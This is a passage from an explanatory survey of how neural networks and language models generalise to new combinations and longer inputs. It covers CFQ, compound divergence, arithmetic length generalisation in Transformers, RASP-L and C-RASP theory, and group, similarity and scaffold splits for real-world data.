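Pretraining on text helped more, but not enough. The table shows accuracy on the three MCD splits of CFQ, as collected in *Compositional Semantic Parsing with Large Language Models* (Drozdov, Schärli and colleagues, 2022). The table includes two versions of T5, the Google language model from the COGS experiments: a small one and one with 3 billion weights. LeAR is a network designed to learn how parts of a sentence combine.

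| Method | MCD1 | MCD2 | MCD3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5-base | 58.5 | 27.0 | 18.4 | 34.6 |
| T5-3B | 65.0 | 41.0 | 42.6 | 49.5 |
| T5-3B with an intermediate representation | 88.4 | 85.3 | 77.9 | 83.9 |
| LeAR | 91.7 | 89.2 | 91.7 | 90.9 |
| Codex with decomposition prompting | 94.3 | 95.3 | 95.5 | 95.0 |

T5-base scored 58.5% on one of the three splits and 18.4% on another, although all three have a compound divergence of about 0.7. Compound divergence therefore predicts accuracy well over its full range but doesn't explain large differences between splits at the same distance. Using an intermediate representation, a form of the answer that is easier to derive from English than SPARQL is, raised T5-3B's accuracy by 34 points, so much of the difficulty lay in the format of the answer.

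Codex is the version of GPT-3 that had solved SCAN by decomposition. Drozdov and colleagues adapted the method, since CFQ questions are harder to take apart and need more knowledge than one prompt can hold:

1. The model parses the question into a tree of phrases, guided by worked examples of parsing.
2. A program selects between 4 and 35 solved questions from a pool of 1,000 training examples, so that together they cover as much of the tree as possible.
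3. The model translates a series of simpler questions, each with the earlier answers in view, and then the full question.

On 500 questions from the first MCD split, decomposition got 94.4% right, but ordinary prompting with solved examples got 80.8%. Much of the improvement over T5 therefore came from the model and the examples rather than the decomposition. Drozdov and colleagues thought it unlikely that Codex had seen the test data, because ordinary prompting did worse and the intermediate questions were new, but 80.8% is too high to rule this out. The divergence also means something different for Codex, because a value of 0.7 describes the distance from CFQ's training set, not from the text Codex learned from.

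Information about sentence structure can help without a larger model. In *Improving Compositional Generalization in Classification Tasks via Structure Annotations*, Kim, Ravikumar and colleagues (2021) turned CFQ into a task of deciding whether a question and a query have the same meaning. A Transformer scored an AUC (the chance that a model ranks a matching pair above a non-matching one) of 0.887 on an MCD split. It scored 0.966 when they allowed attention only between neighbours in the grammatical tree and between matching placeholders. This change only removed connections, which the original network could in principle have learned to ignore. The scores are averages of only two runs on a validation set, and the method requires the trees to be supplied.

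Accuracy on CFQ reached 95% in 2022, which leaves little room to compare strong language models, but CFQ remains the standard example of a controlled split. *Reflective Compositional Grounding for Natural-Language-to-SPARQL*, for instance, a 2026 paper on turning questions into queries, says its tests are not a controlled split of this kind. In the databases it studies, a word in the question may correspond to an unfamiliar relation or a chain of relations, a difficulty CFQ mostly leaves out.

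### Text that no grammar generated

Ordinary text comes with no record of the rules behind it, so researchers have to choose the atoms and compounds. In *On Using Distribution-Based Compositionality Assessment to Evaluate Compositional Generalisation in Machine Translation*, Moisio, Creutz and Kurimo (2023) chose them for Europarl, a collection of translated speeches from the European Parliament. They ran a parser on the English sentences to find the grammatical relations between words. The atoms are these relations and the dictionary forms of the words. A compound is two words joined by a relation, such as "workable" modifying "solution".

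Excluding the 200 most frequent words and those that occur fewer than ten times left about 8,000 atoms and 400,000 compounds. Even a random split had a compound divergence of 0.52 to 0.60, because so many word pairs are rare that a large share of the pairs in the test set never occur in training. In CFQ, which has few rules and many examples, a random split had a compound divergence of zero.

Moisio and colleagues built splits with divergences of 0.1 and 1.0 and trained Transformers to translate English into four languages. They scored the translations with chrF2++, which counts the characters and words shared with a reference translation. From the lower to the higher divergence, the score fell from 54.2 to 50.1 for German and from 50.5 to 48.3 for Finnish. The drops of 4% to 8% across the four languages are far smaller than those on CFQ, but they are hard to compare because a translation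 with one wrong word still gets most of the credit, while a query with one wrong condition gets none. The test sentences also contain many familiar word pairs, because the divergence ignores the most common words.

Moisio and colleagues checked that sentence length did not explain the drop, but say they have not conclusively shown that the benchmark tests compositional generalisation. The method also requires control over the training data, so it does not directly suit models whose pretraining text is fixed.

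### Distance between programs

Voigt, Habeck and Giesen (2026), in *Beyond the Training Distribution*, measured distance between whole programs instead of counting shared parts. Their programs are formulas in one variable x, such as sin(x) + x, with up to six operations. A Transformer receives 1,000 input-output pairs and must write a formula that reproduces them all. Voigt and colleagues listed about 7 million such programs and placed each on two 32-dimensional maps. Programs are close together on the syntactic map if they have similar structure, and on the semantic map if their graphs have similar shapes.

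Their density splits change how often each kind of program appears but don't exclude any. The semantic sample spreads evenly over the semantic map by favouring programs with few close neighbours, and the syntactic sample does the same on the syntactic map. The diverse sample spreads evenly over distinct functions and includes different ways of writing each one. The table shows the percentage of test programs solved at the first attempt.

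| Training sample | Diverse test | Semantic test | Syntactic test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diverse | 19.3 | 18.9 | 19.5 |
| Semantic | 9.9 | 30.5 | 10.6 |
| Syntactic | 15.5 | 13.2 | 18.4 |

The model trained on the semantic sample scores highest when the test programs come from the same sample, but it solves only about a third as many programs from the other two samples. Diverse training gives a lower top score, but the score drops very little when the test programs come from a different sample.

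To make a radius split, Voigt and colleagues drew a boundary around the centre of a map so that 80% of programs were inside, trained a model on some of those, and tested it on both sides. On the semantic map, the model solved 13.1% of programs on each side of the boundary. On the syntactic map, it solved 18.8% inside and 13.0% outside, a relative drop of about 30%. The model could produce unfamiliar curves from familiar structures but had more trouble with unfamiliar structures. Larger models solved more programs, but the gap on the syntactic map did not close. We can't tell how much of that gap arises because the outer programs are harder to write in general, since no model was trained on them for comparison.

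Voigt and colleagues also measured how far each test program was from its nearest neighbour in training. When the training and test samples differed, the programs a model solved were closer to the training data, on average, than those it failed to solve. When the test came from the diverse sample, there was almost no difference. They interpret this as a sign that the models rely on something like approximate retrieval of similar programs. That is plausible, but more distant programs may also be harder, and the models had to answer without intermediate reasoning.

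### What counts as an atom

Compound divergence depends on what the researcher counts as atoms and compounds. In the addition task, if the atoms are whole numbers and the compounds are pairs of them, the random split and the combination split both have a compound divergence of 1, because no test pair occurs in training. If the atoms are tens digits and the compounds are pairs of them, the random split has a divergence close to 0 and the combination split still has 1. Only the choice of tens digits distinguishes the split that would be easy for GPT-2 from the one designed to be harder.

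The second choice also shows a flaw in the combination split. Its test pairs contain only the tens digits 3 and 4, while the training data contains all ten, so the atom divergence is 0.57, far above the limit of 0.02. A better design would hold out pairs of tens digits that together use every digit equally often.

The measure also ignores how inputs relate to outputs. In *Type Diversity Enables Transformers to Generalise Compositionally*, Moisio, Creutz and Kurimo (2026) point out that it uses only the inputs or only the outputs, so researchers have to assume that the task itself is compositional. They also question whether a larger divergence always makes a test harder. They argue that the important factor is type diversity, the number of different ways the training data build a given type of phrase, such as a noun phrase.

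One test used the COGS case in which phrases such as "on the table" modify only objects in training but modify subjects in the test. Transformers had scored 0% on it. The new training data included a different kind of modifier, as in "a man painting the spaceship", on both subjects and objects. Average accuracy rose to 32%, with a standard deviation of 17.6 points across runs, even though "on the table" still never modified a subject in training. When the new modifier appeared only on subjects, accuracy was 0.2%. The network apparently needed training examples showing that subjects and objects accept the same kinds of phrase.

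Adding structures to the training data that never appear in the test makes the two sets less alike, which tends to raise the divergence, but here it made the test easier. Moisio and colleagues conclude that such results contradict the finding that accuracy falls as compound divergence rises. However, *Evaluating Compositional Generalization in Transformers* (2026) used a different measure, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, to compare how often building blocks occur in each position and in pairs, and again found that it correlated with performance. The original correlation came from rearranging a fixed pool of questions, whereas the COGS experiment added new kinds of phrase, so a divergence may be useful for ranking splits of one data set but not for predicting how accurate a model would be with a richer training set.

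## What happens when test problems are larger than any seen in training?

Compound divergence measures how new the combinations in a test set are. A test problem can also be new because it is larger than any in training, as in the size split of the addition task, where training stops at sums of 99. "Larger" can mean several things:

| What grows | In training, for example | In the test, for example |
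|---|---|---|
| The numbers | 58 + 31 | 5,814 + 3,127 |
| The number of items | 5 + 2 + 7 | 5 + 2 + 7 + 1 + 9 + 4 |
| The length of a sequence | Copy 20 letters | Copy 50 letters |
| The depth of nesting | 2 × (3 + 4) | 2 × (3 + (4 × (5 − 1))) |
| The size of a graph | Find the shortest route among 16 towns | The same among 64 towns |

These kinds overlap, since a bigger number usually has more digits, but a network can handle one kind and fail at another.

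### Bigger numbers and more numbers

Saxton, Grefenstette and colleagues (2019) separated some of these kinds in DeepMind's mathematics dataset, introduced in *Analysing Mathematical Reasoning Abilities of Neural Models*. The dataset contains generated school questions in plain text, such as finding the tens digit of a number or solving a pair of equations, with 2 million training questions of each type. The networks read and write one character at a time, and an answer counts as correct only if every character is right.

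The interpolation tests contain more questions of the types used in training, and at most 2% of these questions also occur in the training data. Fifteen extrapolation tests go beyond the training range. Seven use larger numbers or polynomials, six use more numbers in a sum or list, and two draw more letters from a bag in probability questions.

Five recurrent networks averaged between 53% and 58% on the interpolation tests and between 38% and 43% on the extrapolation tests. A Transformer averaged 76% and 50%. The two averages cover different questions, so the Transformer's 26-point gap doesn't reflect the effect of size alone. For instance, testing whether a number is prime was among the hardest question types and has no extrapolation version.

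Performance varied by question type. The networks did well at adding, subtracting and rounding larger numbers than in training, and at comparing more numbers. But they failed completely at adding more numbers than in training. Saxton and colleagues suspect that the networks added all the numbers in parallel instead of keeping a running total. A running total needs only one more step for each extra number, whereas a parallel method may work only for a certain number of terms.

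Another test also suggests that the networks had not learned a general procedure. Saxton and colleagues asked them for sums of the form 1 + 1 + … + 1. The networks were right for up to six ones, answered 6 for seven ones, and gave other wrong answers for longer sums. Yet training included sums of up to ten numbers, and the same networks could correctly add seven varied numbers, some of them in the hundreds. Saxton and colleagues say they have no good explanation. One hypothesis is that the networks combined partial sums and relied on differences between the numbers to keep track of them.

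Nested expressions were difficult for the Transformer even within the training range. It scored at least 90% on adding several numbers and on multiplying or dividing several numbers, but only about 50% on expressions that mixed the four operations with brackets. The answers were of similar size in all three types, but only the mixed expressions required intermediate results. The networks tested on COGS had also failed when nesting was deeper than in training.

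### Sums and graphs outside the training range

In *Logical Tasks for Measuring Extrapolation and Rule Comprehension*, Fujisawa and Kanai (2022) trained three networks on 40,000 pairs of numbers between 500 and 1,500. Each test pair had numbers between 0 and 2,500, with at least one outside the training range. The table gives mean accuracy in per cent over ten runs.

| Network | New pairs inside the training range | Pairs outside it |
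|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 6.9 | 1.0 |
| Recurrent | 99.9 | 1.3 |
| Transformer | 86.0 | 13.5 |

The Transformer answered correctly only when the sum was between 1,000 and 3,000, the smallest and largest sums possible in training. It could correctly add a pair such as 300 and 1,900, in which both numbers are outside the training range, but not 1,900 and 1,900. About 52% of the test pairs have sums between 1,000 and 3,000, and the Transformer got only about a quarter of those right. Which ones it got right depended on the random seed.

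Fujisawa and Kanai suggest that nothing in training pushes a network to produce numbers outside the range of the training answers. This is plausible because the network learns to avoid answers that are never correct during training. Every sum in the training range has four digits and, apart from 3,000 itself, starts with 1 or 2, so an answer that starts with 4 or has only three digits is always wrong there. The image classifiers with fixed labels had the same problem with labels that never occurred in training.

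GPT-NeoX, a language model with 20 billion weights, showed a similar limit. Its training text included the mathematics dataset, whose addition and subtraction answers have up to 20 digits. Fujisawa and Kanai gave it 100,000 sums of numbers with up to 100 digits. It got 650 right, and its errors became large from around 20 digits. This match suggests that the dataset's range may have set the limit, but the training text also included numbers from many other sources.

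*The CLRS Algorithmic Reasoning Benchmark* (Veličković et al., 2022) introduced the best-known test for graphs. It covers 30 textbook algorithms, including ones for sorting and finding shortest paths. Networks train on inputs with 16 items and are tested on inputs with 64. In a graph, this increases the number of possible connections about 17-fold, from 120 to 2,016, and many algorithms also need more steps. Although the training data include each algorithm's intermediate states, the networks in the original study did much worse on the larger inputs. Because the numbers of nodes, possible connections and steps can all increase together, the drop in performance alone doesn't show which increase caused it.

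### Why longer inputs are difficult for Transformers

Most research on larger problems now concerns length generalisation, which means performing correctly when inputs or outputs are longer than any in training. Transformers have at least four difficulties with it.

One reason networks fail on longer problems is that some input positions were never trained. A Transformer usually learns a separate list of numbers, called a position encoding, for each place in the input. If training sequences have at most 20 tokens (the units a model reads, such as digits or letters), training never adjusts the encoding for position 21. In *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?*, Zhou, Bradley and colleagues (2023) trained every position by filling each training input with several independent problems and shifting them along. Their networks still failed to add longer numbers, so untrained positions are only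 part of the explanation.

The second is aligning digits. In "52 plus 148", the tens digit is the first digit of one number and the second digit of the other. To match them, a network has to count from the right-hand end of each number. Nogueira, Jiang and Lin (2021), in *Investigating the Limitations of Transformers with Simple Arithmetic Tasks*, showed that this is hard even without extrapolation. They trained the language model T5 on 1,000 sums and tested it on numbers of the same lengths. With ordinary numerals, which T5 splits irregularly ("132" might become "1" and "32", but "232" might become "23" and "2"), it scored zero on numbers of five or more digits. With each digit as a separate token, accuracy reached zero at 15 digits. When a marker gave each digit's place value, accuracy stayed close to 100% up to 15 digits. With 10 million training sums of up to 30 digits, however, accuracy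 exceeded 99.9% in almost every format, so a network can learn to align digits at the lengths it trains on.

The third difficulty is that attention spreads over more tokens. Attention gives each token a score and converts the scores into weights that add up to 1. Suppose one token is relevant and its score is higher by a than the scores of the other n − 1 tokens. Its weight is then

w = e^a / (e^a + n − 1)

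If the relevant token's attention score exceeds every other token's by a = 5, it gets 89% of the weight among 20 tokens, 43% among 200 and 7% among 2,000. A score difference that is large enough in training can therefore be too small for a longer input. In *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers*, Huang, Yang and colleagues (2024) avoid this by multiplying the scores by log n, where n is the number of tokens. This changes the relevant token's weight relative to each other token from e^a to n^a. With a = 2, the relevant token then gets 95% of the weight among 20 tokens and 99.5% among 200.

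Fourth, a network can find a solution that works only at one length. If every training example requires copying a string of 20 letters after a separator, the network can always read the token 21 places back. This works in training, but a string of 30 letters requires looking 31 places back. Zhou and colleagues saw no length generalisation on a counting task when every training sequence had the same length. When the lengths varied from 1 to a maximum, networks could do the task on sequences twice as long as any in training.

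### One addition with aligned digits

Index hints are a way to remove the alignment problem. Zhou and colleagues put a letter before each digit, using the same letter for the same place value in both numbers and in the answer. They also reversed the answer so that the units come first. In this format, 478 + 327 becomes a4 b7 c8 + a3 b2 c7, and the network works as follows:

1. It writes the hint c and looks up the two digits that follow a c in the question, 8 and 7. They add up to 15, so it writes 5.
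2. It writes b and looks up 7 and 2, which add up to 9. The previous column added up to 15, so there is a carry. The total is 10, and it writes 0.
3. It writes a and looks up 4 and 3, which add up to 7. The digits of the previous column add up to exactly 9, and the network wrote 0 there, which can only happen if a carry came in. That column therefore also passes on a carry, and the network writes 8.

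The answer is c5 b0 a8, or 805. The network only needs to look back one column to find a carry. If the two digits in that column add up to 10 or more, there is a carry, and if they add up to 8 or less, there is none. If they add up to 9, there is a carry when the digit written below them is 0 and none when it is 9. The same procedure works for numbers with 3 digits or 50.

In the usual order, the network has to write the 8 first, so it must work out the carries through all the columns to the right before it writes anything. For random numbers, it rarely has to look far, because only 10% of columns add up to exactly 9. Looking at one column settles a carry 90% of the time, and looking at three settles it 99.9% of the time. A network that never looked further than three columns would get about 98% of random 50-digit sums entirely right.

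Zhou and colleagues therefore also tested models on sums with the longest possible chain of carries, such as 381 + 619. With index hints, models extended to longer random sums in both the usual and the reversed digit order, but only the reversed order worked on longer sums with long carry chains. The usual order also worked on these once the training data contained carry chains of every length equally often, so its earlier failure was partly due to missing examples.

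### Other repairs and how far they extend

Changes to the position encoding are the least task-specific. A relative encoding represents the distance between two tokens instead of their absolute positions, so "three places back" means the same at position 10 and position 100. Longer test inputs can still contain distances that never occurred in training. *The Impact of Positional Encoding on Length Generalization in Transformers* (Kazemnejad et al., 2023) found that Transformers with no position encoding generalized better to longer inputs than those with the common encodings. Such a network can still infer token order because each token attends only to the ones before it.

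Two later methods build digit alignment into the encoding. *Transformers Can Do Arithmetic with the Right Embeddings* (McLeish et al., 2024) introduced Abacus embeddings, which encode each digit's place within its own number. During training, the numbering starts at a random value so that the encodings for higher places are trained too. In *Position Coupling*, Cho et al. (2024) gave digits with the same place value the same position number across both inputs and the answer.

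A scratchpad lets the network write down intermediate results. For parity, the task of deciding whether a string contains an even or odd number of 1s, Zhou and colleagues trained networks to list the hint for each 1 (a letter marking its position), followed by a sign showing whether the count so far is even (+) or odd (−). If the second, third and fifth digits are 1s, the network writes + b − c + e −, and the final minus sign means "odd". Each step requires only finding the next 1 and flipping the sign.

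Having a network write out intermediate steps in a scratchpad can also hurt its performance on longer problems. Networks were good at finding the most frequent symbol in sequences longer than those in training, but did worse when they had to use a scratchpad. The steps they had to write look natural to a person but are harder for a Transformer than the original task.

*Looped Transformers for Length Generalization* (2024) describes networks that take more steps on longer problems by repeating the same layers. It reports better length generalisation than other methods on copying, parity and addition.

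Self-training gradually extends the range of problem sizes a model can solve. In *Self-Improving Transformers Overcome Easy-to-Hard and Length Generalization Challenges*, Lee and colleagues (2025) had a model answer problems slightly larger than its training problems, trained it on its own answers, and repeated the process.

The table compares the training and test lengths for most of these repairs.

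| Repair | Task | Largest in training | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Place-value markers, T5 with 3 billion weights | Addition | 50 digits | 60 digits | 98.8% |
| Place-value markers, T5 with 770 million weights | Addition | 50 digits | 60 digits | 44.2% |
| Place-value markers, either size of T5 | Addition | 15 digits | 20 digits | 0% |
| Index hints, reversed answer | Addition with long carry chains | Just over 40 digits | 50 digits | Most runs perfect |
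| Scratchpad with index hints | Parity | 30 digits | 50 digits | Some runs perfect |
| Scratchpad with index hints | Parity | 40 digits | 50 digits | All runs perfect |
| Abacus embeddings | Addition | 20 digits | 100 digits | Up to 99% |
| Position coupling | Addition | 30 digits | 200 digits | Successful |
| Self-training | Addition | 10 digits at first | 100 digits | Successful after many rounds |

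The largest increases in length beyond the training data came from methods in which researchers told the network which digits belong in the same column. These results show that a Transformer given this information can apply column addition to much longer numbers, but they are weaker evidence that it can discover the alignment from examples. Self-training needs less help of this kind, but by the last round the model has trained on numbers almost as long as those in the test, so it extrapolates only slightly in each round.

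Nogueira and colleagues' results were also unstable. A T5 model trained on sums of numbers with up to 30 digits scored between 20% and 50% on 60-digit numbers, whether it trained on 100,000 or 10 million sums. As training continued, accuracy at the trained lengths always reached 100%, while accuracy on longer numbers eventually started to fall. A validation set with the same lengths as the training set can't reveal this decline.

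Their models made the characteristic error of skipping places in the middle of an answer. In one answer with more than 60 digits, a model trained on 30 digits produced the correct place-value markers from 10⁶⁰ down to 10³⁸, skipped the next ten, and continued correctly from 10²⁷ to the end, so it did not fail by stopping too early.

The two studies got conflicting results from reversing the answer. For T5 with 220 million weights, accuracy on 60-digit sums was 86.2% in the usual order and zero in reverse. The difference in test sums explains part of the conflict. Nogueira and colleagues used random numbers, which rarely have the long carry chains that make the usual order difficult, but that doesn't explain why the reversed order failed completely.

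Markers and written explanations can work better together than separately. In *Induced Natural Language Rationales and Interleaved Markup Tokens Enable Extrapolation*, Bueno, Gemmell and colleagues (2022) gave a version of GPT-3 five worked additions with numbers of up to five digits. When the examples included both explanations and markers, it got about 60% of 14-digit sums right. A smaller T5 model trained on 100,000 sums of up to five digits failed beyond six digits. On SCAN's length split, GPT-3 scored 95.2% with both, 22.5% with markers alone and 2.5% with explanations alone. It could explain a long command correctly and then lose count while repeating an action.

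### Predicting which tasks extend

Zhou and colleagues proposed a general explanation of which tasks Transformers can extend to longer inputs. They restricted RASP, the programming language modelled on the Transformer, to operations that a Transformer should be able to learn as well as perform. The restricted language, RASP-L, has no loops and uses only small whole numbers. A program can compare two positions or move to a neighbouring one, but it cannot do other arithmetic on positions, such as halving one to find the middle of the input.

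According to their conjecture, a Transformer is likely to generalise to longer inputs if three conditions hold:

- One Transformer can perform the task at every length.
- A short RASP-L program can express the solution.
- The training data are diverse enough that no shorter program fits them but fails on longer inputs.

They tested the conjecture on seven tasks, training each network from scratch.

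| Task | Short RASP-L program | Performance on longer inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Count from one number to another | Yes | Near perfect at 150 after training up to 60 |
| Find the most frequent symbol | Yes | Median accuracy 50% at 60 after training up to only 10 |
| Copy a sequence without repeats | Yes | Perfect at 50 after training up to 40 |
| Sort numbers | Yes | Strong at 50 after training up to 35 |
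| Copy a sequence of two repeating symbols | None found | Failed |
| Add two numbers, without hints | None found | No better than chance at 5 or more extra tokens |
| Parity, without a scratchpad | None found | No better than chance at 5 or more extra tokens |

The two copying tasks illustrate the explanation. To copy "a c d b", a network that has just written "c" can find the earlier "c" and write whatever followed it. This method doesn't use absolute positions, so it works at any length. In "a b a a b", the letter "a" is followed sometimes by "b" and sometimes by "a", so the network has to keep track of its exact place in the sequence.

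The conjecture also predicted the result of a test with a held-out property. A Transformer had to decide whether all 20 digits in a string were 1s. Any 0 was among the first 15 digits in training and among the last five in the test. A learner could have ignored the last five digits without making a training error, yet the Transformer got every test string right. In RASP-L, a program that searches for a 0 anywhere takes one line, and ignoring five positions would make it longer. In the shape-colour regime of the PGM puzzles, by contrast, ignoring the colour of shapes may have been the simpler solution.

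Zhou and colleagues could not write a short program for any of the three hard tasks, but this doesn't prove that none exists. They acknowledge that some of RASP-L's restrictions may seem contrived and that the conjecture can't predict how far a network will extrapolate. *How Far Can Transformers Reason?* (2024) disputes the inference that a task is easy to learn if a short program can solve it. It argues that a large Transformer with random initial weights mixes many computations together, so it won't necessarily find a short program even if one exists.

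### Formal versions and recent tests

Huang and colleagues proved a version of the conjecture for an idealised learner. For each length n, the learner chooses a Transformer that fits every example up to length n/2 and is close to the simplest that does. Their measure of simplicity penalises, among other things, attention between distant positions that never occur together in training. If one fixed algorithm of a suitable kind solves the task at every length, then for large enough n the chosen Transformer is right at every length up to n. The proof relies on the preference for simplicity, which leaves the learner only finitely many algorithms to choose from as n grows.

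They used C-RASP, a language based on counting, to decide which tasks qualify. A C-RASP rule can count how many symbols so far meet a condition, add or subtract counts, and compare the result with a fixed number. For example, the rule for "more a's than b's" is #a − #b > 0, which works for a string of any length. Parity has no such rule because its answer changes with each additional 1, and no fixed list of comparisons covers all possible counts. Flip-flop is also outside C-RASP. In this task, a network reads a string of a's, b's and e's and must decide whether the last symbol other than e was b.

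Experiments since then have mostly agreed with the theory. *Born a Transformer -- Always a Transformer?* (2025) notes that length generalisation fails on some tasks that a Transformer can in principle express. Whether a task can be expressed in an extension of C-RASP with simple position operations predicts the results better. In *Algebraic Decomposition Theory for Transformer Length Generalization* (2026), networks trained on strings of up to 200 symbols were tested on strings of up to 500. Accuracy stayed high for rules inside C-RASP and fell with length for rules outside it. These accuracies are averages over the five best runs for each rule, chosen from those with perfect accuracy at the trained lengths. This selection may overstate the successes, but it also means that the failures were not simply failures to learn the training data.

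Researchers have also extended the theory to other problems. *On the Ability of Transformers to Verify Plans* (2026) uses it to predict whether a network can check longer plans. The paper predicts failure on certain plans by showing that checking them would require solving parity or flip-flop. *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)* (2026) describes C*-RASP, whose guarantee also covers a vocabulary that grows with the inputs. Both guarantees assume an idealised learner, which ordinary training only approximates.

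A restricted form of parity is harder to reconcile with the theory. If strings may contain at most 50 a's, C-RASP can express parity by listing the allowed counts (#a = 0, #a = 2, and so on up to 50). The theory therefore predicts length generalisation, but Zetzsche, Jiang and colleagues (2026) report in *Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression* that networks fail on this task.

They attribute this to the number of training examples required. For two restricted forms of C-RASP, they prove that a number of examples exponential in the length of the shortest rule is enough. The length of the rule for parity with at most k a's grows as a power of k, so this bound grows exponentially with k. The rule "more than k a's" only has to contain the number k, which has about log k binary digits, so its bound grows much more slowly, as a power of k. In their experiments, networks extrapolated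 much better on rules like "more than k a's" than on restricted parity.

This makes the failure compatible with the theory but doesn't fully explain it, because the bound gives a sufficient number of examples and a network might need far fewer. The theory is also hard to test in general. Zetzsche and colleagues cite a proof that no algorithm can calculate, for every C-RASP rule, how long the training strings must be, so a defender of the theory could blame any failure on training strings that were too short. The two restricted forms avoid this problem because their bounds can be calculated, although they may be too large to reach in practice.

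The predictions also depend on the format of the task. Parity is outside C-RASP when a network must answer at once. But when Zhou and colleagues let networks write down a sign after each 1, networks trained on lengths up to 40 solved parity at length 50. So even if a Transformer provably can't extend a task to longer inputs in a single pass, a language model that writes out its working first might still succeed.

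## How can data collected from the world be split to test extrapolation?

Addition problems and SCAN commands come from programs, so researchers know the size and parts of every example and can choose which to hold out. Hospital scans, molecules and photographs come without such labels. Researchers split them using records of where or when each example originated, such as the hospital or the date, or by how similar the examples are to each other. The right choice depends on what will be new to the model when people use it.

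| Split | What goes into the test set | Question about later use |
|---|---|---|
| Group | Every example from certain hospitals, authors or chemical elements | Will the model work at a hospital that supplied no training data? |
| Cluster | Whole clusters of similar examples | Will it work on kinds of example unlike those already studied? |
| Scaffold | Every molecule built on certain core structures | Will it work on a new series of drug candidates? |
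| Temporal | Everything collected after a certain date | Will it work next year? |
| Spatial | Everything from certain places | Will it work where nobody has collected data? |
| Extreme | The most unusual examples, or those with the highest target values | Will it cope with rare cases, or find materials better than any known? |

A hospital that will only use a model on its own patients should hold out patients for testing rather than hospitals. If it split the scans at random, scans of the same patient could end up in both the training and test sets.

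### Hospitals, regions and users

WILDS, which Koh, Sagawa and colleagues published in 2021, is the best-known collection of group splits. In one of its ten data sets, the model detects tumours in small patches of lymph-node tissue. It trains on tissue from three hospitals and is tested on tissue from another, where the patients and the way slides are stained and scanned may differ. A standard network correctly classified 93.2% of other patches from the training hospitals and 70.3% of those from the new hospital.

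In another WILDS task, a model identifies how land or buildings are used in satellite images. It trains on older images and is tested on newer ones, and its score is its accuracy in the region of the world where it does worst. A third task is to predict star ratings from the text of product reviews by people who wrote none of the training reviews. Average accuracy was about 72%, but it was about 54% for the reviewer at the 10th percentile. Part of this gap would remain even if the training data included many reviews by the same people, because some people's ratings are hard to predict from what they write.

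### Splitting by similarity

Records of origin don't always show which examples are related. Proteins in different species descend from common ancestors, and chemists who find a promising molecule make dozens of variants of it. Similarity-based splitting tries to find such families in the data and keep each on one side. *ReLaG*, whose peptide results appeared earlier as an example of leakage, introduces a method of this kind. Lavertu, Côté and colleagues designed it to work as follows:

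1. Define a distance between two examples. For peptides (short chains of amino acids), it can be the share of positions at which two aligned chains differ.
2. Link every pair whose distance is below a threshold τ.
3. Divide the resulting network into groups with many links inside them.
4. Assign whole groups, not single examples, to training or test at random.

Comparing every pair in the second step is slow, because 3 million examples form about 4.5 trillion pairs. ReLaG uses an approximate search that skips most of them. It split 3.1 million peptides in 1.7 hours, while Hestia, an earlier method, would have taken an estimated two weeks.

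The third step has to deal with links that arise by chance. If a group were simply everything connected by a chain of links, a single accidental link would merge two unrelated families. ReLaG instead looks for the grouping that maximises

Σ_c [e_c − γ n_c(n_c − 1)/2]

Here e_c is the number of links inside group c, n_c is the number of examples in it, and γ is the probability that two unrelated examples are linked by chance. Each group's score is the number of links inside it minus the number expected by chance. Researchers can estimate γ by shuffling the letters of each sequence, which destroys any family resemblance, and counting the links that remain.

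Suppose two families have five members each and γ is 0.05. Merging them creates 25 new pairs inside one group, which subtracts 25 × 0.05 = 1.25 points. Each link between the families adds 1 point, so they stay apart if there is one link and merge if there are two.

Lavertu and colleagues tested whether such splits predict real performance. This requires labelled data from actual use, which existing benchmarks lack, so they simulated it. In each of 100 repeats, a program generated two sets of 15,000 peptides, each with 1,000 families descended from random ancestors by mutation. They split one set into training and test data and used the other as "production" data, representing what a model is given after release. The table shows how well each test score matched the production score, measured by the correlation between predicted and true values.

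| Split | Test peptides with a close relative in training | Test correlation minus production correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 98.4% | +0.12 (0.86 against 0.74) |
| DataSAIL | 46.5% | +0.004 |
| Hestia | 0.0% | −0.004 |
| ReLaG | 1.9% | +0.005 |
| By true family | 0.1% | −0.006 |

DataSAIL treats splitting as an optimisation problem and minimises the total similarity between training and test data. Individual test examples can still have close relatives in the training data, and almost half did. Yet its test score matched performance in production as closely as the others did. The number of close relatives is therefore a poor guide to how inflated a score is, at least when an algorithm has already reduced the overall similarity.

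The simulation favours methods that hold out families, because every production family was new by design. On eight real data sets of molecules and proteins, 79% to 82% of the test examples in random splits had a close relative in the training set. Random splits also gave higher scores than ReLaG, Hestia and DataSAIL, which gave roughly similar scores. But these data sets have no production data, so nobody can tell which score was closest to performance in production.

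The threshold τ also matters, since a low value splits families apart and a high one merges everything. Lavertu and colleagues use unlabelled production data to choose the threshold at which new groups in production are about as far from the training data as the training groups are from each other. For the handwritten digits of MNIST, the best threshold was zero, which makes every image its own group and gives an ordinary random split. For a set of antimicrobial peptides, it was 0.55.

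### Molecules and proteins

In drug discovery, chemists often want predictions for compounds that nobody has made yet. *Step Forward Cross Validation for Bioactivity Prediction* puts the number of possible small molecules at more than 10⁶⁰, of which chemists have explored very few. The usual way to imitate this situation is a scaffold split, which places all molecules with the same scaffold together in either the training data or the test data. A molecule's scaffold is its core of rings and the atoms that link them, without the side chains.

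However, two molecules can have different scaffolds and still be nearly identical, for instance if a single atom in a ring differs. In *Scaffold Splits Overestimate Virtual Screening Performance* (2024), Guo, Hernandez-Hernandez and Ballester compared scaffold splits with splits that hold out clusters of similar molecules, using 60 data sets of molecules tested on cancer cells. All three kinds of model did much worse on one of the cluster splits than on the scaffold splits. So a scaffold split can also overestimate a model's performance if the library that chemists want to search contains few molecules like those in training.

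Barnard (2025), in *BenchMake*, found that a scaffold split of 1,513 molecules tested against an Alzheimer's drug target was statistically almost indistinguishable from a random split. But her comparison might have missed a real difference between scaffolds, because it turned each molecule's text formula into a count of its characters, which discards the order of the atoms. Two molecules with different rings can have nearly the same counts.

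Testing models that predict how strongly a molecule binds to a protein requires a split that accounts for both the molecule and the protein. Most of these models train on PDBbind, a database of proteins with bound molecules (ligands). The usual test set is a core set of 290 protein-ligand pairs covering 58 proteins, according to *GRIPHIN*, a paper on the same task. Many of the test pairs closely resemble pairs in the rest of the database.

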